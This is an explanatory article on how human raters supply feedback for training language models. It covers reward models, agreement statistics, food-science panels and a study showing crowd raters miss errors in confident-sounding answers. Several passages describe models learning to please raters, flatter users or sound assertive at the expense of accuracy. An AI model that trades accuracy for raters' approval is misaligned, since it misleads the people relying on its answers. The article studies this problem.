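# Expert panels and crowd raters as sources of feedback for language models

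## Who rates language-model answers, and what they are asked

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of documents from the internet. That is a different skill from answering a question well, and a model with no further training will often ignore the request or make something up. To turn it into a usable assistant, developers collect human judgements of its answers and train it further on those judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After training, they also use human judgements to decide whether the new model is better than the old one.

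Raters may be workers recruited online, customers with a thumbs-up button, physicians, translators or the researchers themselves. They may be asked whether an answer is accurate, or only which of two answers they prefer. The term "human feedback" covers all of this. Someone who can spot a wrong drug dose may not know what the person asking wanted to find out, and that person may be unable to spot the error. Whoever collects the feedback therefore has to decide which group should supply which judgement.

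### From choices to a trained model

The usual method starts with a comparison. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They collected about 65,000 such choices and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict them by giving each summary a numerical score. They then trained the summarising model to write summaries that score highly. The reward model replaces the labellers in this last step because training involves far more text than anyone could pay people to read.

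The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives 88 in 100.

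Training compares these predictions with the raters' actual choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty. Only differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

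Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, which takes less work than judging each pair separately. In the final step, OpenAI's researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model drifted far from its earlier version, because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything it has scored before. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

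Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, lists many things that a reward model combines into a single score, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's culture and the on-screen interface. If raters reward something by mistake, the score reflects that too, and the language model learns to produce it.

Outsiders know little about who rates the answers of commercial models or what those raters are asked. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, no open model as of 2026 comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected the data. Developers also use judgements made by other AI models, but do not publish the proportion. Most of what is known about human raters therefore comes from research studies and a few unusually frank company papers.

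### Who rates

Four kinds of rater matter here, and they differ in what they know and in what anyone has taught them about rating.

| Rater | Knows the subject? | Trained to rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd rater: a paid worker recruited online | Not usually | Little |
| End user: someone rating answers to their own questions | Varies, but knows what they wanted | No |
| Domain expert: someone with professional knowledge of the subject | Yes | Often not |
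| Trained descriptive panel: a small group that scores defined attributes | Only as far as the training covers it | Yes, with shared definitions and reference samples |

Raters don't always fit neatly into one category. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, were crowd raters with a fair amount of training in rating but no particular knowledge of the subjects. They came from a freelancing site and a data-labelling company, like other crowd raters, but OpenAI tested them first, trained them on the project and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It also told them to skip answers that called for expertise they lacked.

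End users know what they meant by their own prompts. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their hired labellers had not written the prompts and could misread the writer's intent. Companies collect users' judgements with thumbs up and down, or by showing two answers side by side and asking for a choice. But users may favour answers that agree with them. Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of teaching the model to flatter. That question is still open, as is whether judgements made for pay carry over to people using a product.

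"Expert" is the most confusing of these terms because published studies use it for different groups: the paper's own authors, people with a graduate degree, working professionals such as translators and psychiatrists, or assessors trained in the rating task. A result about experts in one study may therefore not apply to those in another.

Knowledge of a subject and training in rating are separate qualities. A cardiologist may see at once that an answer recommends a dangerous dose but never have agreed with a colleague on what separates a 4 from a 5 on a seven-point scale, while a trained assessor may use the scale consistently and miss the dose. Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback on comparing summaries of forum posts. The labellers came to agree with the researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2 points), while the researchers agreed with each other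 on 73% (±4 points). This suggests that training alone can teach hired labellers to apply the researchers' idea of a good summary about as consistently as the researchers do. However, a general reader could follow the posts, so the result gives no reason to think that instructions could replace expertise in a field such as medicine.

### What they are asked

An attribute judgement rates one defined property of an answer, such as factual accuracy. An overall preference rates the whole answer, on whatever grounds the rater chooses. Raters can give either kind by comparing answers or by scoring a single answer. Most developers train on comparisons and keep scores as extra information.

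The same people can rate an answer's overall quality and judge its specific properties. The InstructGPT labellers rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7 and also ticked yes or no for eleven properties, including whether the answer made up facts, broke an explicit constraint in the request or gave harmful advice. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence as well as overall quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an intermediate form, a proposal to give labellers several rules in plain language and collect a separate preference under each.

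When raters are asked which answer they prefer overall, either they or whoever writes their instructions must decide how much weight to give each quality. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models, because the researchers said this was what they really cared about. A labeller following these instructions could therefore choose one of two answers during training and the other during evaluation.

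Judging a specific attribute of an answer can be hard too. OpenAI first asked labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because they had to guess too much about how someone would use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected class.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images and text, combines judgements of correctness and preference. Annotators whom the paper calls "human experts" say whether each of two answers is correct, and then which one they prefer. Their preference determines which answer counts as better only when both are correct or both are wrong. The same people make both judgements, though the rule doesn't require this.

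A fair comparison of ratings changes either who the raters are or what they are asked, because the results are hard to interpret when both change at once. For example, if crowd raters choose between whole answers while professionals mark individual errors, and the two groups rank the models differently, the difference could come from the raters or from what they were asked.

### What makes a judgement good

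Four properties decide how much a set of ratings is worth.

*Reliability* is how far repeated ratings agree. In a 2012 article on agreement statistics in medicine, McHugh distinguishes agreement between different raters from one rater's agreement with their own earlier ratings. Raters can be inconsistent with themselves. In a study of bone-density X-rays that McHugh cites, coefficients for single raters ranged from 0.15 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

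*Validity* is whether a rating measures what it is meant to measure. The ratings in some early RLHF work lacked it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) trained models to summarise, and the labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the labellers thought the results were good, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The 2019 paper warns against using the same people to train and test a model, because success would show that the model had learned to please them, but not that their ratings "capture what we really care about". Stiennon and colleagues addressed the problem by training labellers to judge as the researchers do, which helps only to the extent that the researchers are right about what a good summary is.

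*Calibration* is how well a rater's stated confidence matches how often the rater is right. A rater who says "90% sure" about a hundred answers is well calibrated if right on 90 of them and overconfident if right on only 60. The term can also mean teaching raters to use a scale the same way, so that one person's 5 means the same as another's. The name "scale calibration" distinguishes this second meaning from the first.

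*Systematic bias* is an error that raters share and make in the same direction. Adding raters tends to cancel out random slips, but not shared errors. Suppose 70% of crowd raters choose a fluent answer over a clumsy but correct one because they miss a false claim in the fluent answer. With ten raters, the fluent answer might get anywhere from five to nine votes, while with ten thousand its share will be very close to 70%. At 70%, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the false answer a score about 0.85 higher than the correct one, and adding raters makes that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

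### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It depends heavily on the question. In *RMB* (2024), another test set for reward models, student annotators agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. Raw agreement also depends on the instructions. In pilot rounds for *Multimodal RewardBench*, the researchers rewrote the instructions several times, and the share of answers that all three annotators judged the same way for correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

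Raw agreement has a weakness: two people who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a hypothetical case, two raters check 100 answers for factual errors. Both find an error in 6 answers, both find none in 86, and each flags 4 that the other passes, so they agree on 92. Each flags 10 answers in all. Two raters who flagged at random at that rate would agree on an error 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and on no error 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. If errors had been common enough for each rater to flag half the answers, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

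Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely in real data. McHugh cites a comparison of human and automated checks on laboratory samples with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555. She recommends reporting both figures, because raw agreement can overstate the raters' reliability and kappa's assumptions about guessing can understate it. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more raters. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, then corrects for chance using how often the raters as a whole chose each category.

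For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient. In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) describe it as the real variation between the things rated, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation due to error. In their example, a real variance of 9.6 and an error variance of 12.8 give a coefficient of 0.43. They suggest reading values under 0.5 as poor and over 0.9 as excellent, but note that no standard threshold exists. A low value may also mean only that the items were too much alike, as when careful raters score fifty equally good answers.

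The intraclass correlation coefficient has several forms, and two of them can give very different results. If one rater scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 5, 6 and 7, the *consistency* form ignores the constant gap and gives a perfect 1, while the *absolute agreement* form counts the gap as error and gives 0.33. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) recommends computing both, since a difference between them is a sign that some raters score systematically higher than others. Training can correct this failure of scale calibration. An error that all the raters share does not show up in any of these statistics, because the raters agree, so finding it requires an outside standard, such as a verified fact.

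Judgements of accuracy can usually be checked against such a standard, at least in principle, but overall preferences often cannot. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45 if each comparison has two equally common outcomes. McHugh would call any kappa under 0.60 inadequate, which is reasonable for laboratory samples. But two people who want different things from an answer can disagree without either being wrong, and training them until they agree would remove the differences that preference ratings are supposed to record.

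## Trained panels and consumers in food science

Food companies have divided product evaluation between two groups for decades. When a company changes a biscuit recipe, by convention it asks a small trained panel to describe the new biscuit and a much larger group of ordinary consumers to say how much they like it. In *Application of Fat-Tailed Sheep Tail and Backfat to Develop Novel Warthog Cabanossi*, for example, 12 trained judges scored two versions of a warthog sausage for aroma, flavour, appearance and texture, and 131 untrained consumers rated how much they liked the taste and look of each. The split design for language models likewise has experts or trained panels judge attributes and users give the overall preference.

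### How a panel learns to describe food

The panel's method, descriptive analysis, starts with screening. Researchers test volunteers on basic tastes, smells and textures, and on whether they can tell similar products apart. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing* (2017), cite an estimate that 30% of volunteers fail. *Sensorial Perception of Astringency*, a review, adds health, medication and verbal creativity to the criteria, the last because panellists have to put sensations into words.

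Next the panel needs a shared vocabulary. In quantitative descriptive analysis, panellists taste the products and agree on their own list of terms. Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) explain in *Comparison of consensus profiles* that the Spectrum method fixes the terms for a type of product in advance and uses several reference points on each scale, which usually makes the training longer.

In training, panellists then learn which sensation each word refers to. *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements* describes a panel that met for an hour a week over four months. The panellists first tasted and smelled reference samples in random order and matched each to a term on the list. Once they knew the terms, they put four or five samples in order of intensity. They then gave scores on a 10 cm line, with a real sample for "none" at one end and one for "strong" at the other. These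 two samples calibrate the scale by giving everyone the same idea of what a 0 and a 10 taste like.

In the actual test, panellists sit in separate booths and score coded samples without knowing which is which, usually more than once. The sausage judges did this in 12 sessions over six days.

Panellists score the same product more than once, so researchers can check the panellists as well as the food. They check discrimination (whether a panellist's scores separate the products), repeatability (whether the same product gets the same score each time) and agreement with the rest of the panel. Suppose three people taste two drinks twice, and the second drink is sweeter. The first person scores the drinks 3 and 7 for sweetness both times. The second gives everything a 5, which is repeatable but doesn't separate the drinks. The third scores them 7 and 3 both times, which separates the drinks and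 is repeatable but disagrees with the others, perhaps because this person mixed up the ends of the scale. *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives* measured repeatability by the spread of a panellist's scores for the same sample, and agreement by the correlation between a panellist's scores and the panel's averages.

A panellist who does badly on these checks may be dropped, which gives researchers some room to get the result they want. In *Sensory Profiling of Burdekin Plum Leathers and Consumer Acceptability*, 11 of 12 panellists gave repeatable scores on 14 of the 23 attributes. The researchers removed the twelfth partly for being inconsistent. They also noted that without this person's scores, a difference in dark fruit aroma that interested them became statistically significant. Setting the rule for removal before looking at the products' results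 would be safer.

Many published panels get less checking than this. *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* looked at 179 panels and found that only around 12% of papers had validated the panel's training, while 20% reported at least one measure of its performance. Almost half simply described the panellists as experienced. So, as with "expert", you can't tell what people can do from the label "trained panel" alone.

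### Why researchers don't ask the panel what it likes

Ares and Varela give two reasons for the convention that trained panels should not be used to measure how much consumers like a food. Panellists learn to set aside their own preferences and apply specific criteria, so after training they no longer judge food as customers do. A panel also usually has about ten members, which is far too few to represent a market even if training had not changed how they judge food.

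The first reason matters more because hiring more panellists would not fix it. Consumers react to a product as a whole and give its qualities different weights, often without noticing, whereas trained panellists have spent months learning to assess each quality separately. Despite the convention against asking trained panels what they like, 15% of the papers in the review of 179 panels used tests of liking.

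Stiennon and colleagues wanted their labellers to judge summaries by the researchers' standard rather than by personal taste, so it made sense to train them. A food scientist would object to that training if the aim had been to find out which summaries Reddit readers enjoy.

### Linking descriptions to liking

Once a company has the panel's descriptions and the consumers' ratings, it still has to connect them. The standard tool is external preference mapping. The panel's scores give every product a position in a space with one dimension per attribute. A statistical method called principal component analysis usually squeezes that space into two dimensions, so that products with similar profiles sit close together on a flat map. The researchers then run a regression for each consumer, or each group of similar consumers, to predict liking from a product's position. (Internal preference mapping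 goes the other way: it builds the map from consumers' liking and fits the panel's scores onto it.)

The simplest regression is the vector model, in which more of something is always better, or always worse:

liking = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the product's coordinates, and b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly liking rises or falls along each axis. The consumer appears on the map as an arrow pointing towards the products they prefer. This model has no best level. *Subjective (dis)utility of effort*, which applies the method to people's preferences among tasks, points out that when the vector model fits someone well, their favourite task would lie outside the set they judged.

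The ideal-point model instead gives each consumer a best position, and liking falls with distance from it. With sweetness as the only attribute, the formula is:

liking = m − b(s − s*)²

where s is the panel's sweetness score, s* is the consumer's ideal level, m is their liking at that level and b says how quickly liking drops on either side. Take a made-up consumer with an ideal of 5, a top rating of 8 and b = 0.25, who tastes five lemonades:

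| | Lemonade 1 | Lemonade 2 | Lemonade 3 | Lemonade 4 | Lemonade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness (panel, 0–10) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Liking (consumer, 1–9) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

A straight line fitted to these points is flat, so the vector model would show no effect of sweetness on this consumer's liking, even though sweetness alone determines their rating. Finding the peak requires adding a squared sweetness term to the regression, which gives liking = 1.75 + 2.5s − 0.25s². This is highest at s = 2.5/(2 × 0.25) = 5.

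The vector model would fail worse if the company had tested only the three least sweet lemonades. Liking rises from 4 to 8 across them, and the best-fitting straight line rises by one point of liking per point of sweetness. Extended to a sweetness of 9, the line predicts a liking of about 12 on a scale that stops at 9, but the consumer would give that lemonade a 4. The line fits the three tested products fairly well, but a company that used it to choose a recipe would make the drink far too sweet.

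Consumers' own ratings suggest that they have ideal levels for attributes such as sweetness. In *How to measure consumer's inconsistency in sensory testing?*, Sipos, Ágoston and colleagues (2023) had 100 people rate ten kinds of biscuit. For each of nine attributes, such as sweet taste or hardness, people said how much they liked it and whether there was too little, too much or a "just about right" amount. When people gave an attribute the top liking score, they also called its level just about right 79.7% of the time. When they gave the bottom score, they called it just about right 11.3% of the time and chose one of the extreme answers, "not enough at all" or "far too much", about 64% of the time. This is weaker evidence for ideal levels than it looks, because "just about right" already means close to what the person wants. Sipos and colleagues use the match to test whether consumers answer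 consistently, and they note that researchers have many such checks for trained panellists but no developed ones for consumers.

People's ideals also differ. If half of a lemonade maker's customers have an ideal of 3 and the rest an ideal of 7, with the same curve as above, the best single recipe has a sweetness of 5 and everyone rates it 7. With a separate recipe for each group, everyone would rate theirs 8. An average over all the customers would hide this, so researchers usually look for groups. In *Biscuits Enriched with Monofloral Bee Pollens*, most consumers preferred biscuits with little pollen, but one of three groups also seemed to like the ones with more rapeseed pollen. *Validation of Optimization Methods for Sensory Characteristics Using Rate-All-That-Apply and Intensity Scales* describes a method by the statistician Danzart that marks the region of the map where each consumer's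 predicted liking is above average, then takes the spot where most of these regions overlap as the ideal product.

According to *Liking Product Landscape*, researchers seldom use the curved models. One likely reason is that they need more data. On a two-dimensional map, the vector model requires estimating three numbers per consumer, while a full quadratic model requires six. If each consumer rates only six products, the quadratic model can usually fit any ratings exactly, even random ones.

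The map also leaves things out. In *Consumer Preference of Traditional Korean Soy Sauce (Ganjang)*, the two main dimensions captured 51.3% of the variation in the panel's descriptions of 36 sauces. If consumers care about something in the other half, a regression on those two dimensions will miss it. No regression can recover an attribute that the panel never scored, and panels often drop attributes that don't separate the products. Ares and Varela illustrate the problem with espresso. A trained panel may find two cups of the same coffee equally bitter even when their foam differs, because its members are good at judging bitterness apart from texture. Some panels even pour the coffee into a thermos first, which destroys the foam. A customer who drinks the coffee with its foam might find one cup too bitter and send it back.

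### Can consumers do the describing?

If trained panels can miss what customers notice, a company might ask customers to describe the food as well. This would also save months of training. Food scientists long held that consumers couldn't describe food reliably, but Moskowitz argued in 1996 that their ratings were similar to a trained panel's. Others disputed the claim, and researchers have since tested both kinds of panel on the same products in many studies.

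The results depend a lot on whether you look at individuals or averages. Ares and Varela describe a study of vanilla milk desserts in which most consumers could not use an intensity scale to show differences in texture, and people understood words like "creaminess" differently. The consumers' averaged ratings, though, showed the same significant differences between desserts as the trained assessors' ratings. Ares and Varela report similar results from several other teams, including Worch, Lê and Punter (2010). *Which value can be granted to sensory profiles given by consumers?* (Husson, Le Dien and Pagès, 2001), one of the earlier defences of consumers, found that their descriptions can show both consensus and reproducibility.

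Later comparisons are mostly favourable to consumers, with exceptions. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Check-All-That-Apply (CATA), Rate-All-That-Apply (RATA)*, tested six pumpkin porridges with eight trained panellists and four groups of 60 consumers, each group using a different simple method. All four methods gave results broadly similar to the panel's. *Consumer Characterization of Commercial Gluten-Free Crackers Through Rapid Methods* found only a moderate match. The RV coefficient, which measures how similarly two sets of data arrange the same products, was 0.62, where 1 means an identical arrangement. The consumers also came up with 74 terms to the panel's 44. But the researchers had told the consumers to ignore appearance, which the trained panel did describe, so the instructions may explain some of the gap.

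Consumers do much better with some tasks than with others. In *Comparison of Check-All-That-Apply and Adapted-Pivot-Test methods for wine descriptive analyses*, Nougarede, Diot and colleagues (2023) had untrained students describe white wines. When the students ticked words on a list, about 50 students were enough to show a clear link between wines and words, and a wine that the researchers secretly served twice got nearly the same description both times. When similar groups compared each wine with a reference wine, even 60 students were not enough. Ares and Varela recommend tick-lists, ranking and sorting for consumers over the numerical scales that trained panels use, because people without shared reference samples don't interpret the scores in the same way.

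*TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) measured how much averaging helps, using data from untrained consumers who had rated how similar plant-based meat and dairy products were to the animal versions. For each pair of products, the researchers checked whether a consumer put them in the same order as the average of the other raters. Guessing would match that order half the time.

| Raters | Share of pairs in the same order as the panel average |
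|---|---|
| One consumer (median) | .650 |
| Three consumers | .685 |
| Five consumers | .725 |

Individual consumers were poor judges by this measure, and at least a quarter of the individual results were no better than guessing. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only .077. The full panel's ranking was still fairly stable. Its split-half reliability, which compares the rankings produced by two halves of the raters, was .825. Thomas and colleagues treat that figure as the rough limit on how well anyone could predict the ranking.

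These numbers measure how quickly small groups approach the view of a large group of consumers. Thomas and colleagues had no trained panel, so they couldn't test whether one would have reached the same view. The numbers also come from ratings of similarity to meat or milk, and the results might differ for ratings of liking.

Ares and Varela favour consumers for most purposes, but even they reserve some tasks for trained panels. Trained panels are better at detecting small differences, and a developer can use their scores to work out more precisely what to change in a recipe. They are also the practical choice for checking every batch that leaves a factory. Consumers are usually cheaper for a company that needs descriptions only a few times a year, because a trained panel costs money to maintain between tests.

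Ares and Varela wrote that the debate over trained panels versus consumers had "already come to an end", but their paper drew six published commentaries, including Symoneaux's (2017) *Trained panelists versus consumers for sensory description*. In *Authors' reply to commentaries on Ares and Varela*, Ares and Varela (2017) answered that the paper had served its purpose by fuelling the debate.

### What carries over to text

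The biggest difference between rating food and rating text is that food panels measure sensations. A chemist can measure the sugar in a lemonade, but how sweet it tastes depends on the people tasting it, and the average rating from a well-trained panel is about as good a measure as anyone has. Whether an answer gives the right maximum dose of a drug doesn't depend on the raters, and someone can check it by looking up the dose.

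Agreement with the group is a better check on food panellists than on people who rate a language model's factual accuracy. A panellist who keeps disagreeing with the panel is probably making mistakes, so researchers have reason to retrain or remove that person. But a rater who disagrees with everyone else about a fact may be the only one who knows it. A better way to test these raters is to give them answers with known errors and count how many they find.

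Other properties of text, such as how confident or friendly an answer sounds, are closer to taste because they depend on the reader. A panel could therefore plausibly learn to score them with reference passages at each end of the scale, as the supplement tasters did with their samples. Measuring length needs no panel because a computer can count the words, although only readers can judge whether an answer is too long.

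Training may also transfer poorly. Ares and Varela cite work by Chollet, Valentin and Abdi (2005), who found that trained assessors did no better than consumers at telling unfamiliar products apart. This is a minor problem for a biscuit company, whose panel will mostly taste biscuits. But language models get questions on subjects as different as tax law and kidney disease, and practice at finding errors in one is unlikely to supply the knowledge needed for the other.

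The food industry's domain experts are the professional tasters of coffee, tea and wine. They have long experience with one product, but usually nobody has screened them or trained them to score alike. Ares and Varela cite a wine study in which members of a trained panel agreed with each other more than the experts did, while the experts distinguished the wines on more of their attributes. A trained rater and a cardiologist may differ in the same way when they judge medical answers.

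Learning what is good from what people like can reward defects. In an olive oil study that Ares and Varela describe, quality experts marked some oils down as fusty, musty or rancid, but most consumers liked the oil more when it had those defects. A producer who followed a preference map built on those consumers would make the oil more rancid. That might be reasonable, since people who enjoy musty oil aren't wrong about what they enjoy. But if users prefer answers that contain a certain kind of false claim, a regression of their preferences on expert scores will give that kind of error a positive weight, however carefully the experts have marked it.

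## Assertive wording and the factual errors crowd raters miss

Crowd raters can only mark down a false claim if they notice it, and a confident-sounding answer may give them less reason to check. To test this, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models answer in a cautious or an assertive tone, then asked people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to look for errors. The crowd raters marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most there when they checked a sample themselves.

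### What an overall score leaves out

The study's first experiment used 900 texts, most written by four language models and the rest by people. The tasks were summarising news articles, describing products from their specifications and answering how-to questions. One group of crowd raters scored each text from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked yes or no for each of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition, refusing a reasonable request and inconsistency with the request, such as misreporting the article. Using two groups kept the list of errors from influencing the overall scores.

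Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowers the overall score:

score = a − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here e is 1 if the text has that error and 0 if not, and w is the number of points the error takes off the score. The weights were fitted with Lasso, which favors small weights and sets a weight to zero if it adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten errors kept a nonzero weight. Refusal lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. The four errors with zero weight each occurred in under 1% of texts, so the result doesn't mean that raters are indifferent to, say, harmful answers.

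The low weight on factual errors could mean that raters don't much mind them or don't notice them. A regression can't separate these explanations, but another result from the study is relevant. The people who marked errors also gave an overall score at the end, and their scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that people who have just looked for errors take them into account. If so, the low weight is partly due to raters missing factual errors when they aren't looking for them.

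The match may also be closer because a rater's general impression of a text affects both the error marks and the score. The study's attention check suggests that this happens. In some pairs, the researchers replaced one answer with an answer that the same model had written to a different request. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. Moving an answer doesn't make its facts any less true, and the researchers had told raters to pass correct information on factuality even if it was off topic. Raters still marked more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the misplaced answers. Trained food panellists practise for months to score one quality without being influenced by the others, while these raters had only written instructions.

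### Changing the tone

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added one of four hidden instructions to requests: respond cautiously, as if you didn't know the topic; respond with authority; use simple language; or use complex language. Baseline requests had no added instruction. Five models produced 1,500 answers. Separate groups of crowd raters gave overall scores, marked errors, and rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Their ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone.

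The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers really contained. To estimate that, the authors marked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves. These are the rates of factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowd raters | Marked by the authors | Crowd rate as a share of the authors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
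| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowd raters marked far fewer errors than the authors in every row. This alone wouldn't be very worrying. The authors may have been stricter, and if crowd raters missed the same share of errors in every answer, they would still tend to mark more errors in the answers that had more. A reward model learns from differences between answers, so it could still learn which ones are more accurate.

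The gap also widens as the tone becomes more assertive, which matters much more because it puts the answers in the wrong order. The crowd rated the cautious answers least accurate and the assertive ones most accurate, while the authors' marks gave the opposite order. A developer who used the crowd's marks to reward accuracy would therefore reward an assertive tone, even though the assertive answers in the authors' sample had about twice the error rate of the cautious ones. Hiring more crowd raters wouldn't help, because the bias is systematic.

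The raters were judging a single attribute, with a yes-or-no question about facts, and the tone still affected their answers. Asking about one property at a time is therefore not enough to stop other properties from influencing the judgement.

A lack of specialist knowledge cannot be the whole explanation either. Raters could check for inconsistency by comparing the answer with the request on their screen, yet the crowd found it in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the authors found it in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. Anyone can see whether a text repeats itself, but the crowd marked repetition in 1.2% of assertive answers and the authors in 10.5%.

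Raters probably missed some errors because they were rushed. The instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Prolific workers got £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay across the whole study was over £13 an hour. If error-checking paid about the same rate as the other tasks, they spent less than three minutes reading each pair and looking for seven kinds of error. Raters with more time might catch many of these mistakes without any expertise. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained raters with an incentive to be careful.

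### How well the result holds up

The sample is small. The reported percentages are consistent with 12 wrong answers out of 59 with no added instruction, 6 out of 48 with the instruction to be cautious and 14 out of 57 with the instruction to be assertive. By the usual formula, the 12-point gap in error rate between cautious and assertive answers has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

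There is stronger evidence that the crowd's marks are biased. Even if the cautious and assertive answers were equally accurate, crowd raters would have marked factual errors in the cautious ones three times as often. The gap between crowd and authors grows by 17 points from cautious to assertive answers, again with a margin of error of about 15 points. It grows by only about 6 points from baseline to assertive answers, which could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference between cautious and assertive answers is therefore good, but there is only weak evidence that an assertive tone hides more errors than a model's ordinary tone.

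The authors are language researchers who had predicted the result, not independent experts, and the tone couldn't be hidden from them because it is part of the text. Someone who expects assertive answers to conceal errors may check them more closely. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their marks are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". Marks from outsiders who didn't know the hypothesis would be better evidence.

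Another weakness is that the models wrote a new answer under each instruction, so the content changed along with the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, the model Command 52B gave a recipe under the assertive instruction, but under the cautious one it gave a disclaimer and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater who marks down the cautious answer may be objecting to its content rather than its tone. A cleaner experiment would present the same claims in both tones.

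Leaving out refusals could also have biased the comparison. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. If the models refused the requests they would have handled worst, the remaining cautious answers would look unusually accurate. Hosking and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when refusals are included.

All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. People's reactions to a confident tone are less likely to have changed in three years. But if newer models make fewer and subtler mistakes, raters may find the remaining ones even harder to spot.

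### Does preference training make models more assertive?

Crowd raters gave higher quality scores to more assertive answers, with a correlation of 0.68. Different people rated quality and assertiveness, so one person's general impression can't have produced the link. Still, the figure probably overstates how much raters like assertiveness. Those rating assertiveness judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a persuasive answer is close to what many people mean by a good one. Refusals may also have raised the correlation, since raters disliked them and they were common among the cautious answers. Hosking and colleagues don't say whether they left refusals out of this calculation.

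Answers written under a hidden instruction to be assertive got only slightly higher quality scores than answers written with no instruction, while those written under a hidden instruction to be cautious scored lowest. Raters seem to penalize caution more than they reward extra confidence.

If raters prefer assertive answers, training on their preferences should make a model more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence of this. At a given level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. But the models differ in size and training data, and both had preference training, since Cohere had trained Command on human preference scores by another method. Two of the three authors worked at Cohere, and the comparison favoured its model. Hosking and colleagues recognise that a proper test would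 start from one base model and train copies of it in different ways.

### Do people still prefer confident answers?

Newer studies have looked for the same preference in large collections of existing votes. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts and vote for one. The voters are end users rather than crowd raters. An AI model labelled which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared those labels with the votes. Their measure is:

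strength = (2p − 1) × r

Here p is how often the vote went to the answer with more of the trait, and r is the share of pairs in which the comparison applies. Making more confident statements had a strength of 0.10, and admitting limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05. If one answer was more confident than the other in half the pairs, a strength of 0.10 would mean that the more confident answer won 60% of those pairs. This preference is real but mild, well below the 0.17 for structured formatting and about equal to the 0.11 for being more factually correct.

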